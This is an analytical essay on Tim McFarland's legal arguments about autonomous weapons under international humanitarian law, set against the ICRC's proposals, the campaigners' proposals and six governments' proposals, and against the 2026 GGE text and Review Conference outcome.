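The risk of an unlawful attack grows greatly with time, even if nothing else changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an unlawful attack in any given minute. The total risk is about 0.1 per cent over ten minutes, but about 6 per cent over ten hours. In reality, the chance per minute would also be higher over the town. IHL has no figure for how much risk is acceptable, so two careful commanders could follow McFarland's method and disagree.

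The ICRC's technical report supports much of this reasoning. The ICRC finds that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and time can make the results more predictable. But it doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The sea mission might qualify, but the town almost certainly would not. The ICRC also warns against relying too much on supervision. An operator needs to understand the situation, have time to act and have a working link, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily. A person with a stop button might therefore not be enough over the town.

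Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty under which a person normally chooses every target, with exceptions that states agree on in advance. For purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, a supervisor's veto might be enough. A weapon that loiters in search of targets would need more human control, because conditions can change after launch. They agree with McFarland that no single level of control suits every weapon, but they want states to set the levels together beforehand rather than leave the choice to a commander under pressure.

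### Trust and control

McFarland's *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* summarises an article that went online in 2023 in a journal's 2022 volume. It begins by noting that engineers often speak of trust, while regulators speak of control. Engineers want an AI system to be trustworthy for a given task, such as telling military from civilian objects, and they want users to trust it only as far as its abilities justify. The idea of relying on trust is almost absent at the GGE.

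McFarland thinks the difference matters because existing law has almost no rules on how people should relate to the weapons they operate. States, engineers and soldiers are together creating the norms through what they say, build and do. If engineers and regulators work from incompatible ideas, a weapon could meet one group's requirements and fail the other's.

Research on organisations describes two possible relationships between trust and control. They may be substitutes, as when managers check less on employees they trust more, or they may reinforce each other, since good checks can give people a reason for trust. McFarland is cautious about applying either idea to machines. He suggests that one possible solution is for the law to set limits "without intruding unduly into how those limits are met". Designers would then have to ensure that operators never need to trust a system beyond those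 limits.

A rule of this kind might forbid a drone from attacking after it has lost contact with its operator for one minute, and let engineers decide how to achieve that. A more intrusive rule would require an operator to watch a video feed throughout the flight. The first rule is more flexible and would probably last longer as technology changes, but under the second everyone knows what the operator is supposed to be doing.

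McFarland argues that because the law already seems to leave room for both trust and control, new rules should interfere with the relationship no more than necessary. Here he is stating a preference about regulation, not just describing present law, even if he remains neutral on whether states should build the weapons. Campaigners could draw the opposite conclusion, since the law may leave the question open only because its drafters did not expect machines to select targets.

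### Dignity, public conscience and easier wars

The control discussed so far is a way of keeping attacks lawful. Many people want a human involved for other reasons, and McFarland lists several at the end of his 2018 post. He writes that if these reasons are persuasive, a separate requirement for a minimum level of human involvement may have value. He objects only to presenting these reasons as arguments about control.

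The argument from public conscience rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and applies to cases that no treaty covers. The ICRC's ethics report treats it as a safeguard against assuming that anything treaties do not prohibit is allowed. The report also acknowledges a dispute over whether the clause is a binding legal test for weapons or an ethical guideline.

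If the clause is a binding test and machines that kill people are contrary to the public conscience, existing law may already prohibit some autonomous weapons, and McFarland's main legal conclusion would need a large exception. The ICRC cites polls that suggest general opposition, but calls them only a potential marker of the public conscience. The clause has a clearer record as a reason for making new law. The ICRC reports that considerations of humanity and public conscience have led states to negotiate treaties on particular weapons.

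The argument from dignity is that it matters how people are killed, as well as whether they are. Amoroso and Tamburrini put it in terms of shared humanity, arguing that someone facing an autonomous weapon can never appeal to the humanity of a person on the other side. One reply is that the victims of artillery and high-altitude bombing can't either. This weakens the argument but doesn't quite defeat it, because a person did choose those targets. The ICRC considers the concern most acute for weapons that target people directly.

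In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on attacks better than people do. This kind of objection passes the test McFarland set in his 2015 article, because it would still apply if the machine performed as well as a human. Neither better sensors nor a definition of control based on whether an operation stays lawful would answer it.

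McFarland's proposed minimum of human involvement does less to address the worry that governments will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. An operator can approve every attack safely from a bunker a thousand kilometres away, so requiring human involvement would do little to make war politically harder. Remotely piloted drones already raise the same problem.

McFarland's approach answers campaigners who say that a weapon is out of control, and therefore unlawful, whenever nobody is supervising it. They would have to show which legal duty someone could not meet in a particular operation. He doesn't rebut the ethical case or say whether he finds it persuasive. A post on the ICRC's blog the following month also warned that agreement on human control might not settle the ethical questions.

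As a separate requirement, states could insist, for reasons of dignity, that a person decide on every attack against human beings. This rule would prohibit the weapons that campaigners most want to ban, and it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. McFarland could accept it without changing his account of present law. Campaigners would no longer have to prove that machines are bound to break the existing rules, but they would have to persuade states that killing by machine is wrong even when it is lawful.

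## How his position compares with the proposals for new rules

The Campaign and the ICRC both want a rule against machines that attack people. Some governments want rules that stay much closer to existing law, and in September 2026 the GGE agreed on a text that nearly everyone considers a compromise. McFarland is not known to have published any comment on these proposals or on the 2026 talks. His latest known articles, from 2023, deal with weapons that learn and trust in weapons, so the comparisons here are inferences from his writings.

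### The Campaign's treaty

Elizabeth Minor works for Article 36, which helps to steer the Campaign. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, she explained the proposed treaty to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023. The treaty would prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It would also prohibit weapons that people cannot adequately understand, cannot limit enough in area or duration, or cannot otherwise keep under meaningful human control. States could use other autonomous weapons, but only under such control.

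McFarland could probably accept much of what Minor proposes. Minor wants users to know what else a weapon might attack besides its intended targets. A drone that looks for large, hot engines might attack a bus as well as a tank. A commander who doesn't know this cannot judge whether it is lawful to send the drone along a village road. McFarland already holds that commanders need enough information to meet their duties.

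McFarland and Minor differ more over who should set the limits. Minor objects that IHL gives no guidance on how long a single attack may last or how large an area it may cover. Autonomous weapons can extend both until the person responsible has only a vague idea of where force will be used. McFarland's approach would also rule out some long searches, but it leaves that decision to the commander. Minor would have a treaty require limits on time and area, though she doesn't propose figures either.

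In discussing weapons that target people, Minor argues that automated killing treats human beings as objects and that existing IHL doesn't address this. This argument is compatible with McFarland's account of current law. They would disagree only if McFarland opposed changing the law, and he has not said that he does.

McFarland and Stop Killer Robots disagree about accountability. In its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026, the campaign argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. McFarland thinks the law can often hold a commander or a state responsible even if nobody supervised the weapon. But the campaign also welcomed draft measures to help users understand their weapons, and he would have little reason to object to those, since they give operators information they need.

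### What the Red Cross would add

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those that target people. It wanted the rest to be limited in their targets, duration, area and scale of use, with humans supervising and able to step in.

The ICRC updated this position in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It accepted the GGE's draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but asked for two additions.

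One proposal, from the ICRC, was a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, and not only against civilians. Suppose an autonomous gun covers a strip of ground between two armies, where no civilian can go. It must still not fire on a wounded soldier who crawls out or an enemy who walks forward to surrender. McFarland's approach would probably forbid the gun if nobody could stop it in time, but allow it if an operator could, or if tests showed that it recognised surrender reliably. The ICRC's ban would make no such exception, partly because police forces, armed groups or criminals might also get hold of the technology, a risk outside the scope of McFarland's book.

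The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under present law, a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops. The ICRC's rule would forbid any attack on the bus with an autonomous weapon, because the ICRC worries that the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. McFarland shares the concern about out-of-date information, but his answer would depend on the attack. A two-minute flight with a live view of the bus might be lawful, but an afternoon's unsupervised search for it almost certainly would not be.

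That rule is simpler to apply and harder to abuse, but commanders would still have to consider the risk to any civilians near the target.

The ICRC presents these restrictions as additions to existing IHL, which it says may need strengthening. It can therefore agree with McFarland that IHL does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class and still want a treaty.

### The draft from six governments

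Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States submitted draft articles to the GGE in 2023. The title describes them as "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law" (IHL). Their definition of autonomous weapons, which Minor quotes, is close to the one the GGE provisionally agreed in 2024, but refers only to "lethal force". The articles would prohibit designing autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or in such a way that nobody could anticipate and control their effects as IHL requires. For other autonomous weapons, they list precautions such as limits on targets, time and area. They contain no general ban on targeting people.

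This proposal is the closest to McFarland's legal position. It starts from the existing duties of people and states, and leaves armed forces a good deal of freedom in how to meet them. He would probably dispute little in it as a statement of law.

Its weakness is that it mostly prohibits what is already illegal, though spelling out how old rules apply to a new weapon can help the engineers and lawyers who have to check it. But McFarland has observed that existing law has almost no rules on how people should relate to the weapons they operate, and a restatement of IHL cannot add many. The outline for regulation in his book also follows existing CCW protocols, which bind the states that join them. He may therefore be more open to a binding instrument than some of the six governments.

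Minor thinks Britain is waiting for others to set the terms. She points out that earlier British governments resisted new law on other weapons, then changed their minds once other states had started negotiating.

### The text of September 2026

The GGE's own text grew out of a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, shows how much the group was considering before the final cuts. It affirms that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as McFarland has argued for years.

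The main clause on the human role was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft then listed measures that states should take, including these:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Ensure that its users are people for whom its effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled", partly through limits on its targets, duration, area and number of attacks.
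- Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission.
- Ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could recall might still satisfy the last measure if it flew over an empty stretch of sea and switched itself off after ten minutes. McFarland reaches much the same result. The measure on learning is perhaps stricter than his view, since he would let a weapon learn within limits that its developers had set and tested, but how much stricter depends on what "significantly" means.

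The December prohibitions mostly repeated IHL. For example, states were not to use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. One paragraph went further by barring states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. Because this rule covers possession as well as use, it partly addresses the complaint that IHL does too little before a war begins.

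In den Bosch removed the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward, and Australia was broadly supportive.

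States also argued about the word "human". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the word with both "judgment" and "control". She also wanted a ban on systems that target people, but was willing to leave that for negotiations. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation defended "human control", arguing that someone must be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a violation.

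By the last day, the phrase seems to have become "control and human judgment". Türkiye used those words in a United Nations transcript when it stated for the record that they create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. If "human" describes only the judgment, a government could argue that software may supply the control. McFarland came close to this argument in 2018, when he described autonomous control as an exercise of human control. The new wording suits that argument but doesn't strengthen it.

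The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. It recommended that the Review Conference endorse the text and decide, also by consensus, how the work should continue. In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. But Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

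### Was the definition the obstacle?

In July 2020, McFarland described the talks as "mired in disagreement even about how to define AWS". He thought part of the obstacle was that people still disagreed about what "autonomous" means, with some seeing a machine and others a substitute soldier. He also acknowledged other causes, including strategic interests and ethical differences. If the talks stalled, he warned, there was a real chance that states would get no further opportunity for comprehensive regulation beyond existing law.

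The record supports him in part. States had no provisional definition until 2024, and they were still arguing about it on the last day of the 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He also explained how it treats groups of targets. If a commander finds a particular column of tanks and sends a missile to attack it, the commander has already chosen the group. If the commander instead sends a drone that looks for tanks of a certain type and selects which ones to attack, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about more than wording, because the definition can change which weapons a treaty covers.

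But states agreed on a working definition and remained deadlocked. They also accepted that duties and responsibility stay with people, which is the main legal consequence of treating the weapon as a machine. Campaigners accept this too, and Minor calls autonomous weapons "tools that people use". The two sides still disagree about a treaty, although they now share most of the premise that McFarland thought divided them.

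McFarland identified a real problem in 2020, but a lack of political will has turned out to be a larger one. States now disagree mostly about whether to bind themselves. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian benefits. Türkiye joined the consensus on the GGE's text but insisted that the work should not become a step towards a treaty. Governments may have found the definition easier to accept because it committed them to so little. It is without prejudice to any future understanding, and states may well reopen it if they negotiate binding rules.

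### The Review Conference

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now usually calls itself, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating new rules. By the middle of the conference, 98 states favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is many more than the 29 that the Congressional Research Service counted as supporters of a pre-emptive ban, because a treaty could regulate most autonomous weapons without banning them.

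Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended on 21 November with states agreeing to develop new rules within two years but leaving open whether these would be legally binding.

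States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they arrived at that wording. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but this part of his account is consistent with the agency reports.

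Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. The Associated Press reports that both also want more freedom to develop such weapons. McFarland's work supports only the claim that existing law applies, and his 2023 article on trust and control even suggests that the law could set some limits. A government that won't discuss "prohibitions and restrictions" is asking for more freedom than his work supports.

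The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Campaign, told Farge that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and the Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In September it had asked for a mandate to start negotiations, which the conference did not provide. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome as a glass "half full or half empty". KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a longer version of the Associated Press story, reports that she urged states to start work as early as the following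 Monday.

Existing law therefore remains the only binding law on autonomous weapons for now, much as McFarland feared in 2020. States could still make a treaty outside the CCW, where one government could not block the rest, and some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider this. Minor argued in 2023 that the CCW would produce no binding outcome, and that new rules would be worth having even without some of the major military powers. Such a treaty would not bind governments that refused to join, and Russia, the United States and Israel might all refuse. If they did, their use of autonomous weapons would still depend on how they read existing IHL.
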